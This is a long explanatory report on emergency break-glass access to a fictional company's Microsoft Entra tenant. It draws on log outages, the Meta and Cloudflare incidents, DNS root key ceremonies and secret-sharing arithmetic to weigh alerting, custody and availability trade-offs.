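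Tarn can announce the day of the drill but not the hour, the account or the workstation. The person who receives the alert then has to report all three from it, and Ines compares the answers with the log that the second person at the drill kept. A reply that only acknowledges the drill fails the test. If an intruder signed in on the same day, this comparison would show an extra sign-in.

Frequent real use weakens alerts more than drills do. Røstad and Edsberg's Norwegian study, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), examined the access logs of a hospital's patient record system. It found that staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and that they used this exception too often and too widely for it to count as one. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* gives the number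 of people involved as 12,298. That is an average of about four self-authorised records each, so a snooper need not stand out by the number of records opened.

American hospitals have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one system at the University of Michigan's hospitals collected more than four million access records in a single week. At ten seconds each, reviewing them would take about 11,000 hours, or a full week's work for 278 people. Hospitals therefore tended to check accesses by hand only after a complaint, or when the patient was famous. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation of a large hospital, found that checking even a few per cent of the entries in which staff had extended their own access would be a very large job.

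*Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes that software look for a reason behind each access, such as an appointment between the doctor and the patient, and leave only the unexplained ones for people to read. Some legitimate accesses will still be unexplained, but people will have fewer to read. The doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) accepts that clinicians must be able to bypass the rules in a crisis, and recommends fitting the rules more closely to how care works so that staff need to bypass them less. Similarly, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the electronic cabinets that dispense drugs on wards, describes nurses overriding the cabinets' checks when nothing was urgent. The reasons included queues at the machine and confusion about when an override was allowed.

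Tarn could develop the same habit. Suppose that Tomasz needs approval to activate his administrator role, but the approver is often in meetings, so Tomasz starts borrowing the emergency key once a week. Suppose also that Tarn has one real emergency every five years and one break-in every ten, and that staff correctly recognise drills. Without the borrowing, Tarn gets three unexplained alerts in ten years, one of which is a break-in. With it, Tarn gets about 523, still including only one break-in, and nobody would investigate the 300th alert as carefully as the first.

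Ines could tell Tomasz to stop, but the approvals would still be slow, and he would find another way round them. Adding a second approver would remove his reason for borrowing the key. Tarn should treat any use of the emergency account outside drills and emergencies as a fault in its ordinary arrangements, and fix it.

### Records that never arrive

An alert with a threshold of zero fires on any recorded sign-in, so it stays silent both when nobody signs in and when logging fails. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* (2024) traces a loss of logs in September 2024 to a bug in an internal Microsoft monitoring agent, the software that uploads log data. A fix for a different fault in Microsoft's log collection service triggered the bug at about 23:00 UTC on 2 September. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September and two weeks later began restarting the agents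 periodically, which helped only in part. Some of the data cannot be recovered.

The malfunction affected nearly every service that Tarn's alert depends on: Entra ID's sign-in and activity logs, the logs that customers route to Azure Monitor, and the alerts in Microsoft Sentinel, which many security teams use instead of Azure Monitor for such alerts. Sources give different dates for the gap. Business Insider, which first reported the loss, quotes a notice to customers that dates the malfunction from 2 to 19 September. Mitiga (2024) dates the Entra problem from 5 September, with full repair expected by 3 October. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had rolled back a change to the service and informed all affected customers, and that no intrusion was involved.

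A smaller gap had occurred that summer. *Microsoft Incident* (2024), the software company Graphisoft's copy of a Microsoft notice, says that for 40 days from 19 June some customers could not see the final error results of some MFA attempts in their sign-in logs. A configuration change had caused the problem, and Microsoft fixed it with a hotfix. During that period, a reviewer at an affected customer might have seen a sign-in attempt but not that the second factor had blocked it.

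A quarterly drill is unlikely to catch faults like these. It has about a 19% chance of falling within a given 17-day gap. Even then, if the fault loses one record in five at random, the drill's own record has an 80% chance of arriving, so the drill would expose the fault only about 4% of the time.

A daily signal works much better. Ines signs in every working morning anyway, so she can add a rule that messages her whenever a search finds her first sign-in of the day, and investigate if no message comes. There were 13 working days between 3 and 19 September 2024. The chance that all 13 records would have arrived is 0.8¹³, or about 5%, so she would have had about a 95% chance of discovering the fault. Real losses probably come in clusters rather than at random, which would lower that figure, but the message takes her no extra effort and uses the same log, workspace and search as the emergency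 alert.

Some customers have lacked records because they had not paid for them. Help Net Security reports that in 2023 Chinese hackers read email belonging to American organisations and government agencies, and that critics blamed Microsoft for reserving some kinds of log for customers with its premium audit service. Those logs might have exposed the intrusion sooner. Microsoft later gave the logs to all government agencies using Purview Audit, whatever their licence, and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

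Longer log storage matters because Tarn inspects the account only every 90 days. If Ines finds an unfamiliar key at one drill, somebody may have added it the day after the previous drill, and the record of who did it would be about to expire from a 90-day log. If Tarn had postponed the drill, the record would already be gone. Ines should set the workspace to keep sign-in and audit records for at least 180 days, since the change at Purview Audit does not affect the workspace.

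### Acting as an administrator without signing in

Even a perfect sign-in alert would have missed an intruder who used a flaw that Mollema found in July 2025. Some of Microsoft's internal services used undocumented credentials, called Actor tokens, to act on a user's behalf when communicating with other services. An older interface to the Entra directory accepted these tokens but did not properly check which tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore have used his own test tenant to act as any user, including a Global Administrator, in almost any other company's tenant. He thought the flaw probably did not affect Microsoft's sovereign clouds. He tested the individual steps only on his own tenants.

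An intruder who used the flaw against Tarn could have acted as the emergency account while both of its keys were still in their safes. He would not have signed in, so the log would have held no sign-in to trigger the alert. A strict Conditional Access policy on the account would not have stopped him, because Conditional Access did not apply to the tokens. The older interface also did not log reads, so he could have copied the lists of users, roles and policies without any record of it.

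Changes usually did produce audit records, but those records made it look as if a real Global Administrator had done the work. Mollema and two colleagues noticed that the records gave the administrator's sign-in name beside the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange, and he published a search for this inconsistency.

He reported the flaw on 14 July. Microsoft released a worldwide fix on 17 July and further restrictions on 6 August, and told him it had found no sign of abuse in its internal records. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public entry for the flaw, gives it the maximum severity of 10. Microsoft said in its notice that customers did not need to do anything, and SecurityWeek (2025) objected that such brief notices can hide how serious a flaw was. Both positions are reasonable, because Tarn could not have prevented or repaired the fault, but a customer who knew the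 details could have searched its own old logs for the inconsistency.

Tarn can still prepare for a flaw of the same kind. An alert on any action logged under the emergency accounts would have fired when an intruder made a change as one of them, even without a sign-in. The intruder might have acted as Ines instead, since her name appears in the log all the time. Ines can guard against that by checking a weekly list of the changes logged under her name for any she didn't make. Neither measure would reveal an intruder who only read data.

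### An alarm the administrators cannot reach

Tarn should keep the final alarm somewhere that none of its own administrators can control. It could hire a monitoring firm and have Entra ID send the firm a copy of the sign-in and audit logs as they are written. The firm would store the logs and run the searches in its own systems, where a Global Administrator at Tarn has no rights. An intruder who took over the whole tenant could delete the workspace and the first alarm, but not the records already sent to the firm.

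The firm should change the searches or the list of phone numbers only when two named people at Tarn ask for it, one of whom should work outside IT, such as the finance director. Otherwise, whoever controls Ines's account could write to the firm in her name and have the alarm turned off "for maintenance". The firm should confirm each request by phoning a number it already holds.

Someone who can't use the emergency accounts should receive the call along with Ines, because an insider who borrowed the key might otherwise be the only person called. The finance director can do this without understanding the log. She only has to ask who opened the safe and expect an answer, and she can check the seal on the key's bag, which a software fault can't alter.

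Log forwarding is still a setting inside Tarn's tenant, and an intruder with full control can turn it off, so Tarn must treat missing logs as an alarm. Its 300 employees sign in all day, so an hour without records on a working morning means that something has failed. Gaps are harder to interpret at night and on Sundays, so Tarn can schedule a few tasks to sign in every hour during those times, under accounts with no useful rights. Missing records then trigger the same phone call as an emergency sign-in, although this means an ordinary fault will occasionally wake Ines.

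A monitoring firm is also another supplier that an intruder can attack to reach its customers, as happened with Okta. The copied logs would show him who Tarn's administrators are and when they work. The firm should receive only the logs, with no account in the tenant and no right to change anything there. It then can't disable the emergency account itself, so its instructions need to cover what happens when Ines doesn't answer. After two unanswered calls in ten minutes, it rings Tomasz and then the finance director, who has the printed page that says where the second key is and who may use it.

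## Outages that locked operators out: Meta in 2021 and Cloudflare in 2025

Most of the precautions described so far make emergency access harder to misuse, but some also make it slower. Meta and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of what happens when that access is slow or missing. Each company broke its own network by mistake, Meta in 2021 and Cloudflare in 2025, and each fault also blocked some of the tools engineers needed to repair it.

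### How Facebook disconnected itself

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for more than five hours. The company, which changed its name to Meta later that month, connects its data centres through a private worldwide network called the backbone. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that its staff had run a command during routine maintenance to check how much backbone capacity was available, but the command cut every connection in the backbone. A bug in the tool that checks such commands had let it through. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, told Communications of the ACM that it was alarming for one audit tool to be a single point of failure.

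A safety feature then made the outage worse by cutting off Facebook's own DNS servers, which turn names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. These servers announce to other networks how to reach them, and they withdraw the announcement if they lose contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a broken cable, because users then go to another site. This time every site lost contact at once, so all the DNS servers became unreachable even though they were still running.

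Facebook's engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the network, and many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate needed DNS. The company's out-of-band access, a separate connection to its equipment for use when the main network fails, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why.

Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centres. It had deliberately made these buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify even with physical access, so the engineers needed extra time to activate the secure access procedures. Krebs on Security (2021) relayed a New York Times reporter's account that employees' badges no longer opened the company's buildings. Facebook's own report does not mention badges.

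Outside observers could time the outage from the routes and addresses that disappeared. The table combines observations from *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by Martinho and Strickx of Cloudflare, and *Facebook Outage Analysis*, which Medina (2021) wrote for the network monitoring company ThousandEyes.

| Time (UTC) | What outsiders saw |
|---|---|
| 15:39 | Facebook's network withdraws the routes to its DNS servers |
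| About 15:50 | The name facebook.com stops working |
| About 21:00 | Facebook's network begins announcing routes again |
| 21:20 | The name works again |
| About 22:45 | Most users can reach Facebook |

Moving the address records to an outside DNS provider would not have helped that afternoon. Other networks could keep using their old copies of Facebook's server records for two days, so some users would have waited longer than the outage lasted. A company has to arrange outside DNS before an outage. Medina points out that Amazon already kept its records with two outside providers.

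The engineers also couldn't switch everything back on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the fairly smooth restart to its "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. It had never simulated losing the entire backbone.

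### Which logins failed at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 began with a change to database permissions that doubled the size of a file Cloudflare's bot detection reads (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). The larger file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that handles customers' traffic.

Several other Cloudflare products relied on that software, including Workers KV, a data store that many Cloudflare services read from, and Access, which checks users' identities before letting them into a company's internal applications. Turnstile, which distinguishes people from bots on login pages, also failed.

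| Who was signing in | What happened |
|---|---|
| Employees of customers that use Access | Most could not sign in until staff began a bypass at 13:05, but sessions already open kept working |
| Customers opening the dashboard, where they change their Cloudflare settings | Most could not sign in from 11:30 to 13:10, or from 14:40 to 15:30 |
| Cloudflare's own staff | Security systems kept some of them from tools they needed |

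The last row comes from a plan that Cloudflare published a month later, which does not name the tools. The dashboard failed a second time after Cloudflare had repaired the main fault at 14:30, because a backlog of sign-in attempts overwhelmed it.

Access failed closed, so nobody whose sign-in failed got into an application. Customers could still change their settings to work around the outage if they had an open dashboard session or an API token, a credential that lets software change the settings directly. If Tarn used Cloudflare, it could keep such a token in reserve, but it would have another emergency credential to guard. The intruder who breached Cloudflare in 2023 got in with a forgotten service token.

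Cloudflare's staff spent much of the first two hours unsure whether they were under attack. At first the faulty file appeared and disappeared every few minutes, so the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. A team that may be under attack has good reason to hesitate before bypassing its own security checks. At 13:05 staff put Workers KV and Access on an older version of the traffic software, which reduced the errors, and at 14:24 they stopped distributing the faulty file.

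Cloudflare had already had a similar chain of failures in June 2025, when a storage failure behind Workers KV took down Access, Turnstile and parts of the dashboard for 2 hours and 28 minutes (Hartman and Desai, 2025, *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*).

Cloudflare had a shorter outage on 5 December, lasting about 25 minutes. While protecting customers against a newly disclosed software flaw, its staff switched off an internal testing tool, which exposed an old programming error. Cloudflare (2025) reported failures for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Staff declared an incident three minutes after switching off the tool and reversed the change 21 minutes after that.

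### What Cloudflare changed

In *Code Orange* (2025), published on 19 December, Cloudflare admitted that both outages took too long to fix because security systems kept staff from the tools they needed. In some cases, circular dependencies delayed the fixes further.

A circular dependency exists when repairing a system requires that same system to be working. The dependency can be direct, or it can pass through several services that nobody thinks of as connected. Medina describes one at Google in 2019, when maintenance accidentally took down the controllers for one region of its network. Engineers could not quickly restore the controllers because they reached them through the network that had failed. The outage lasted about four hours.

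Cloudflare uses "break glass" to mean procedures that let certain people raise their privileges to deal with a serious incident, not a separate account. In its plan, Cloudflare promised to review all these procedures, remove circular dependencies or make them quick to bypass, and hold exercises more often. By the end of March 2026, the right people were to have the right access in an emergency. Cloudflare also decided to release configuration changes gradually, as it already did with new software, so that a mistake would reach only part of the network.

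The work itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026, when a new automated task began removing internet routes that belonged to customers. Cloudflare had written the task to replace a risky manual process. The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, and the outage lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). The dashboard still worked this time, so some customers restored their own routes. About 300 blocks had also lost their settings, and engineers had to restore those. A planned system for returning quickly to an earlier saved state was not yet in use.

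By the start of May, Cloudflare had announced that the plan was finished. It said that it protects its own infrastructure with the products it sells, and that only a handful of people could use its earlier emergency routes, which reached only some of the tools. After an audit, it built backup authorization routes for 18 key services. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April, a week after the deadline.

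These are Cloudflare's own claims, and its announcement does not explain what credential the new routes require or how Cloudflare would detect misuse. There are good reasons to withhold those details, but without them outsiders cannot tell whether the routes are as secure as the normal ones. The eighteen routes bypass the usual checks, so they would interest an intruder like the one who read Cloudflare's tickets in 2023.

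Later incidents show little about whether the backup routes work. On 16 October 2026, customers of Cloudflare's service for the US government had trouble signing in to the dashboard and to applications behind Access for 1 hour and 13 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *Cloudflare outage on Oct 16, 2026* (2026). The dashboard had trouble again on 26 November for 2 hours and 13 minutes, and Cloudflare (2026) reported more errors on 1 December. The status notices for these incidents do not give a cause or mention staff access. The plan has not made the dashboard reliable, but only an outage that disables Cloudflare's own sign-in products will properly test the backup routes.

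### Listing what the emergency route needs

Tarn can look for circular dependencies on one sheet of paper. Ines lists everything she needs to use the emergency account: a network connection, an identity service, a workstation, people and access to a building. Next to each item she writes what it depends on. Then she picks an emergency and crosses out everything it could make unavailable. If a crossed-out item has no substitute, she couldn't use the account in that emergency.

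Suppose that ransomware spreads through Tarn's office overnight and Ines shuts down the office network to contain it.

| Needed | What Ines finds | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Struck out, because she has shut it down | A mobile connection from another provider |
| Identity service | Still available, because the emergency account exists only in the cloud | None needed |
| Workstation | Struck out, because the ransomware may have reached it | A second secure laptop, kept switched off with the spare key |
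| People | Available, but their phone numbers are in a file on the office server | A printed list |
| Building | Struck out, because the door badges rely on the office server | A metal key held by two people |

The account itself would have worked, so a list that covered only the account would not have shown a problem. The door and the phone numbers are on the list only because Ines asked what each item needs.

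If Entra ID itself fails, Ines has to strike out the identity service, which has no substitute. An emergency account cannot sign in to a service that is down, and only Microsoft can repair the service. Tarn therefore needs a way to work without Entra ID for a day, such as a printed list of urgent orders and customers' phone numbers.

The method would have ruled out Facebook's main network in 2021, along with every tool that needed DNS, leaving out-of-band access and travel to the data centres. Before the outage, Facebook would presumably have counted out-of-band access as available. A list includes only known dependencies, and *Worth Reading* (2023), a network engineering blog's notes on an earlier Cloudflare outage, concludes that a company finds the unknown ones only through a full disaster recovery test, "not a fake one".

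Tarn's quarterly drill is partly fake in this sense, because Ines does it on a working network with the wiki open. Once a year, she and Tomasz could run it on a Saturday with the office network switched off. They should first work out how to switch the network back on by hand, or the drill could cause a real outage.

### What a slower route would have cost

If each company had also required a second person's approval for emergency access, and getting it took 30 minutes, the effect would depend on when staff asked. The table gives each outage's length up to the main repair, which for Facebook was when its DNS name came back.

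| Outage | Actual length | Approval sought only once the fix is known | Approval sought when the incident begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | 5 h 41 min | 6 h 11 min (9% longer) | Little change, since engineers had to travel anyway |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 3 h 2 min | 3 h 32 min (16% longer) | Little change, if staff could diagnose the fault without the restricted tools |
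| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 min | 55 min (more than double) | About 34 min |

The November figure is the time from the first customer errors at 11:28 to the repair at 14:30, about three hours. Cloudflare's later plan gives about two hours and ten minutes, which doesn't match the company's own timeline.

In the two long outages, finding the fault and reaching the equipment took most of the time, so a half-hour approval would have been acceptable if staff had requested it immediately. A company can automatically request emergency access whenever it declares a serious incident. Staff may sometimes receive access they don't need, so it should expire after a few hours.

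The December outage was different because engineers only had to reverse a change made minutes earlier. Making them wait for approval would have prolonged the failure for more than a quarter of Cloudflare's traffic, with little gain in security. An engineer who can only restore previous settings cannot read customers' data or create new accounts. On-call engineers can reasonably hold that power all the time, though each reversal should still set off an alert because it might bring back an old weakness. Only broader powers would then need the slower approval process. This approach would not have been enough in February, when engineers could not simply reverse the change because it had deleted the settings they needed to restore.

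Santosh Janardhan, who wrote Facebook's report, defended the slow entry to its data centres, arguing that greatly increased day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. The arithmetic supports him if such events really are rare. If the physical protections added two hours to an outage that happens once in ten years, they would add an average of 12 minutes of downtime a year, while guarding the routers every day. But the people who lost WhatsApp for an afternoon bore much of the burden and had no say in the decision.

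His argument also assumes that engineers had to travel to the data centres. They went because both remote routes had failed, and a working out-of-band connection might have let them repair the backbone remotely, with no change to physical security. Intruders would also want that connection because it leads to the equipment that runs the whole network. Facebook would have to protect it as strictly as the main route, using a sign-in that doesn't depend on the main network or its DNS.

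## Sealed credentials and shared custody: the DNS root key

Tarn locks its emergency security keys in safes, so somebody has to reach a safe and open it before Ines can sign in. Tarn accepts this delay, which is like the one at Facebook's data-centre doors. The benefit depends on who can open the safe and whether they could do it unnoticed.

### Safes, seals and combinations

A fireproof safe protects a security key from a fire that might itself cause the emergency, but staff can't reach the key if the fire brigade has closed the street. Tarn therefore follows Microsoft's advice to use separate sites, keeping one key for each account at the office and another at its warehouse.

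Neither safe protects against an employee who is allowed to open it, so Tarn can put each key in a single-use, tamper-evident bag, which nobody can open without leaving visible damage. Each bag has its own serial number. Ines signs across the seal, and the finance director writes the number in a notebook that she keeps at home. Somebody who borrows the key overnight could buy an identical bag and forge the signature, but he would struggle to find a bag with the same number. The seal doesn't stop him from using the key, and it helps only if somebody checks it. Tarn can check the bags monthly in a few minutes. If it checks them only at its quarterly drills, a thief may have had the key for almost three months.

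When Tarn changes a safe's combination after somebody leaves, the new combination has to be hidden somewhere. If Ines seals the office safe's combination inside the warehouse safe, and the warehouse safe's inside the office safe, Tarn cannot open either one when the people who remember the combinations are away. Cloudflare found similar circular dependencies among its tools. A sealed copy of one combination should be kept outside both buildings.

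GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, suggests two ways to store an emergency credential. An organisation can split a password into two parts and keep them in separate safes, or it can register two security keys and keep those in separate safes. If the password is split, a burglar has to open both safes, but a flood that destroys either part locks the organisation out. Either security key works alone, so the organisation can still log in after a flood at one site, but a burglar has to open only one safe.

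A thief who has eight of a password's 16 characters must guess only the other eight, which leaves 94⁸, or about 6 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. At a trillion guesses a second, he could try them all in under two hours, while trying every possible 16-character password would take more than a trillion years. Entra ID would never accept guesses at that speed, but a thief who had copied an encrypted file could test guesses that fast on his own computers.

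### Australia's rules for custodians

Australia's Information Security Manual has rules for looking after break-glass credentials, but the country's blueprint for Microsoft's cloud does not. The September 2026 edition of the manual (ASD, 2026) gives each break-glass account a custodian, who should be the only party that knows its credentials. If anyone else gains access to them, even with permission, the custodian must change the credentials and then test the account.

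Staff may use the account only for specific authorised activities, and the organisation must log each use centrally. ASD warns that the system might not produce any event logs, so the agency also wants a written record of who used the account, why, and what they changed.

The custodian rule works well with sealed storage. If only Ines knows a password, Tarn is locked out when she is ill, so it needs a sealed copy that Tomasz can open. Ines is still the only one who knows the password while the seal is intact, and she should change it once the seal is broken.

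The rule has to be adapted for a security key, because Tomasz cannot copy the private number inside the device. But he would learn the PIN that unlocks the device, and while signed in he could register a second key for himself. After he has used the account, Ines should change the PIN, compare the registered keys with her written list, sign in once to test the key, and seal it in a new bag.

ASD requires less testing than Microsoft. Its manual asks for a test when an organisation first sets up emergency access and after each fundamental change to its infrastructure, but not every quarter. Another ASD control requires organisations to disable privileged access after 45 days of inactivity, and its wording makes no exception for break-glass accounts. If Tarn applied it literally and held a drill every 90 days, it would disable its emergency accounts halfway between drills. An organisation that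 follows the manual needs a documented exception or a drill every six weeks.

### The key that signs the top of the internet

Leaving a secret that many organisations depend on with a single custodian is risky. The best-documented alternative protects DNS, the system whose loss made Facebook unreachable. Ordinary DNS answers include no proof of their origin, so an intruder who can alter them can send people to a fake website. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. The .com zone signs a record identifying the key for example.com, and the root zone, the list at the top of the system, does the same for .com. No higher zone can do this for the root, so computers that check signatures keep their own copy of its public key.

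The private half of that key is the root key signing key. Anyone who stole it and could intercept a victim's traffic could forge answers for any name in the system. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, looks after the key through its IANA function. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, has a separate key for everyday signing. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes how Verisign sends IANA the public keys for the next quarter a month or two before each ceremony. IANA then signs them with the root key, so it normally needs the root key only four times a year.

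The root key stays inside hardware security modules, devices that make signatures internally and resist extraction of the key. IANA keeps them at two facilities, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires smartcards from three of seven custodians, known as Crypto Officers, to activate a module. The officers come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, or Verisign. Enough of them must stay in the room while the module is active.

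Each officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the facility, and the officer's card stays in the box. A thief who stole three metal keys would still have to enter the building and open the safe. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. The PIN therefore adds no secrecy, but no officer can lock everyone out by forgetting it.

IANA broadcasts the ceremonies live, and outside auditors attend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) assigns separate roles for running the ceremony, controlling the safes and witnessing. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) is the public record of the 12 August 2026 ceremony and includes the archived broadcast, the audit footage and a plan to destroy two hardware modules. Participants follow a script and record any departure from it as an exception. Exceptions appear to be common. In LACNIC's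 *DNS Root Key Signing*, a Crypto Officer mentions that a ceremony was the first without one in two years in the role.

This openness supports one of the policy's main aims, preventing anyone from stealing or using the key undetected. If IANA staff cannot account for a backup at every moment of its journey to a facility, they must treat its key as compromised and never put it into service.

IANA has to be this strict because it cannot follow ASD's rule and change the key after every use. The computers that check signatures need time to learn a new key. ICANN published the current key in the root zone on 11 January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026. It had planned to change the key every three years, but the previous change was in 2018. ICANN blames the delay on the pandemic and a move to new hardware. It reported that the latest change went as planned, though some systems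 had been affected, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. IANA will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

### A safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, IANA's staff found during routine maintenance in El Segundo that they could not open one of the safes. *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020) relays a press account that a locking mechanism would not retract. Some participants had already flown in, and the repair could not be finished by the backup date, the day after the planned ceremony.

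In *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), IANA scheduled the repair for Friday 14 February and the ceremony for Saturday at 18:00 UTC, but the work overran. At 22:10 on Saturday, Davies (2020), who heads IANA, wrote in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. The new start time, 00:00 UTC on Sunday, was 75 hours after the one set before the postponement.

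The quorum of three cards out of seven lets IANA do without four custodians, but it didn't help with this fault because everyone needed the material behind the same lock. The fault did not disrupt the internet because the ceremony was preparing signatures for a quarter that was still more than six weeks away. IANA could also have moved the ceremony to Culpeper. Its policy only requires it to be able to hold one at 30 days' notice.

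Tarn can't wait three days for a locksmith, let alone 30 days for a meeting. At every drill, it should open both safes, not just test the key from the nearer one. It should also keep a locksmith's number with the printed procedure.

### Splitting a secret so that a few holders reveal nothing

The cards let officers use the key but cannot restore it if every module breaks, so IANA keeps encrypted backups. It splits the key that decrypts the backups among seven other custodians, any five of whom can rebuild it. Each custodian must prove once a year that they still have their share.

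IANA calls this a threshold secret sharing scheme. The best-known kind, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on two points determining a straight line. Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Ines picks a random number, 15, and draws the line 42 + 15x. She gives the three people the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 57, 72 and 87. Any two of them can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0 to find the secret. The first and third shares, for instance, differ by 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15 and the secret is 57 − 15 = 42.

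One person alone has a single point, and a line through it could start anywhere. In ordinary arithmetic with no negative slopes, he would still learn that the secret cannot exceed 57. The scheme avoids this by counting as on a clock, here one with 97 positions, where 0 follows 96. Each of the 97 possible secrets then fits his share with exactly one slope. Ines was equally likely to choose any slope, so he learns nothing about the secret from his share.

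To require three people, Ines uses a curve with two random numbers, such as 42 + 15x + 8x². On the same clock, the five shares are 65, 7, 62, 36 and 26. The first three holders recover the secret by calculating 3 × 65 − 3 × 7 + 62 = 236, then subtracting 97 twice to get 42. Any two holders can fit a curve to every possible secret, so together they still know nothing about the real one. In general, a rule of k out of n needs k − 1 random numbers. Real systems use a clock with far more than 97 positions, so that nobody can try them all.

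In a secret-sharing scheme that requires three shares, a thief with two is no better off than one with none, however fast his computer. Splitting a password in half does not give this protection, because either half spares the thief most of the guessing.

A secret split into shares is vulnerable when the holders combine them, because anyone who copies the whole secret at that moment no longer needs the holders. A hardware module that requires three cards keeps the key inside, so every use requires three cards, but a flaw in the module could let someone use the key without them. IANA uses cards for routine signing and shares only for disasters, and it recombines those shares only in a controlled ceremony.

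### The numbers

Suppose, using invented figures for comparison, that each holder has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that a thief can use that holder's key, card or share, and a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency. Suppose also that what happens to one holder doesn't affect another. With two full copies, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance that both holders are unavailable is 0.1², or 1%.

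If any three of five holders can grant access, a thief needs at least three of them. The chance of getting exactly three is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², because there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Adding the much smaller chances of getting four or five gives 0.12%. Tarn is locked out if at least three holders are unavailable. The same calculation with 0.1 in place of 0.05 puts the chance of that at 0.86%.

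| Arrangement | Chance of compromise | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Two full copies, either works | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two parts, both needed | 0.25% | 19% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Any 3 of 7 (the root key's cards) | 0.38% | 0.02% |
| Any 5 of 7 (the root key's recovery shares) | 0.0006% | 2.6% |

The 3-of-5 rule is better than two copies on both measures, and about 84 times better on compromise. The two rules for the root key also suit their purposes. Routine signing has to go ahead, so the rule for the cards favours availability. Secrecy matters more for the recovery shares, which are seldom needed and are kept outside the guarded buildings.

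However, the quorum causes fewer lockouts than two copies only while each holder's chance of being out of reach stays below about 12%. Ten per cent may be reasonable for people who have a month's notice, but Tarn needs its holders within an hour, perhaps at night. If the chance is 30%, two copies fail in 9% of emergencies and the 3-of-5 rule in 16%.

Entra ID doesn't check for a quorum when someone signs in with a security key, so Tarn has to enforce one with locks. It could keep one key at each site in a safe that takes two people to open, with four different people in all. A thief would need both people from the same site, which has a chance of about 0.5%, and Tarn would be locked out 3.6% of the time, using the original figures. For a company of 300, losing 2.6 percentage points of availability seems a good trade for cutting the risk of theft by a factor of almost 20. The four people don't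 need to know anything about Entra ID, so they can include the finance director and the warehouse manager.

### When the holders fail together

In April 2020 the custodians of the root key all became unavailable at the same time because the pandemic kept them from travelling. *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported the ICANN board's warning that outages might follow if too few people could meet, starting in July in the worst case. If the seven custodians' absences had been independent, with a 10% chance each, five or more would have been unavailable at about one ceremony in 5,700, but it happened at the forty-first.

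IANA had four custodians send in the keys to their boxes, and staff took their places, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The Register (2020) adds that IANA had considered drilling the boxes open. IANA moved the ceremony from Virginia to California, where the staff were, and produced nine months of signatures instead of three. It had amended its key policy on 7 April to allow this. IANA now withholds signatures prepared so far ahead until shortly before they are needed. The signatures are much safer to store than the key, since a thief could not use them to sign anything new.

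Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025), staff can still drill the boxes open, filming themselves as they do, if the officers cannot attend and the ceremony cannot wait. The cards are inside and the PIN is public, so the quorum does not physically prevent ICANN's own staff from using the key. A government that could compel them might get a signature without approaching any of the officers. It probably could not keep this secret, because the officers would find their locks damaged or replaced at that site's next ceremony. The quorum mainly makes misuse visible, which is less useful for protecting a secret that a thief needs only once, such as one that unlocks model weights.

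A state can also threaten one holder's relatives, bribe another and burgle a third. Because it can choose whom to approach, a 5% chance for each holder is too optimistic. At 30%, a thief defeats the 3-of-5 rule 16% of the time, compared with 51% for two copies. At 50%, the quorum is no better than a single holder, and above that it is worse. The root's custodians are easy to find because they appear on a public broadcast. Tarn doesn't need to publish its list of holders and should keep it in the restricted runbook.

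Shared custody is weakened most when one event can affect every holder. Suppose Tarn's five holders all work in one IT team, and there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all their shares, such as a bribed manager asking each of them for theirs. The chance of compromise under the 3-of-5 rule then rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, almost all of it from that one event. Adding two more holders from the same team would not lower that 1% risk. Similarly, a 2% chance that a flood cuts off the whole town would make lockout almost as likely with the quorum (2.8%) as with two copies (3%).

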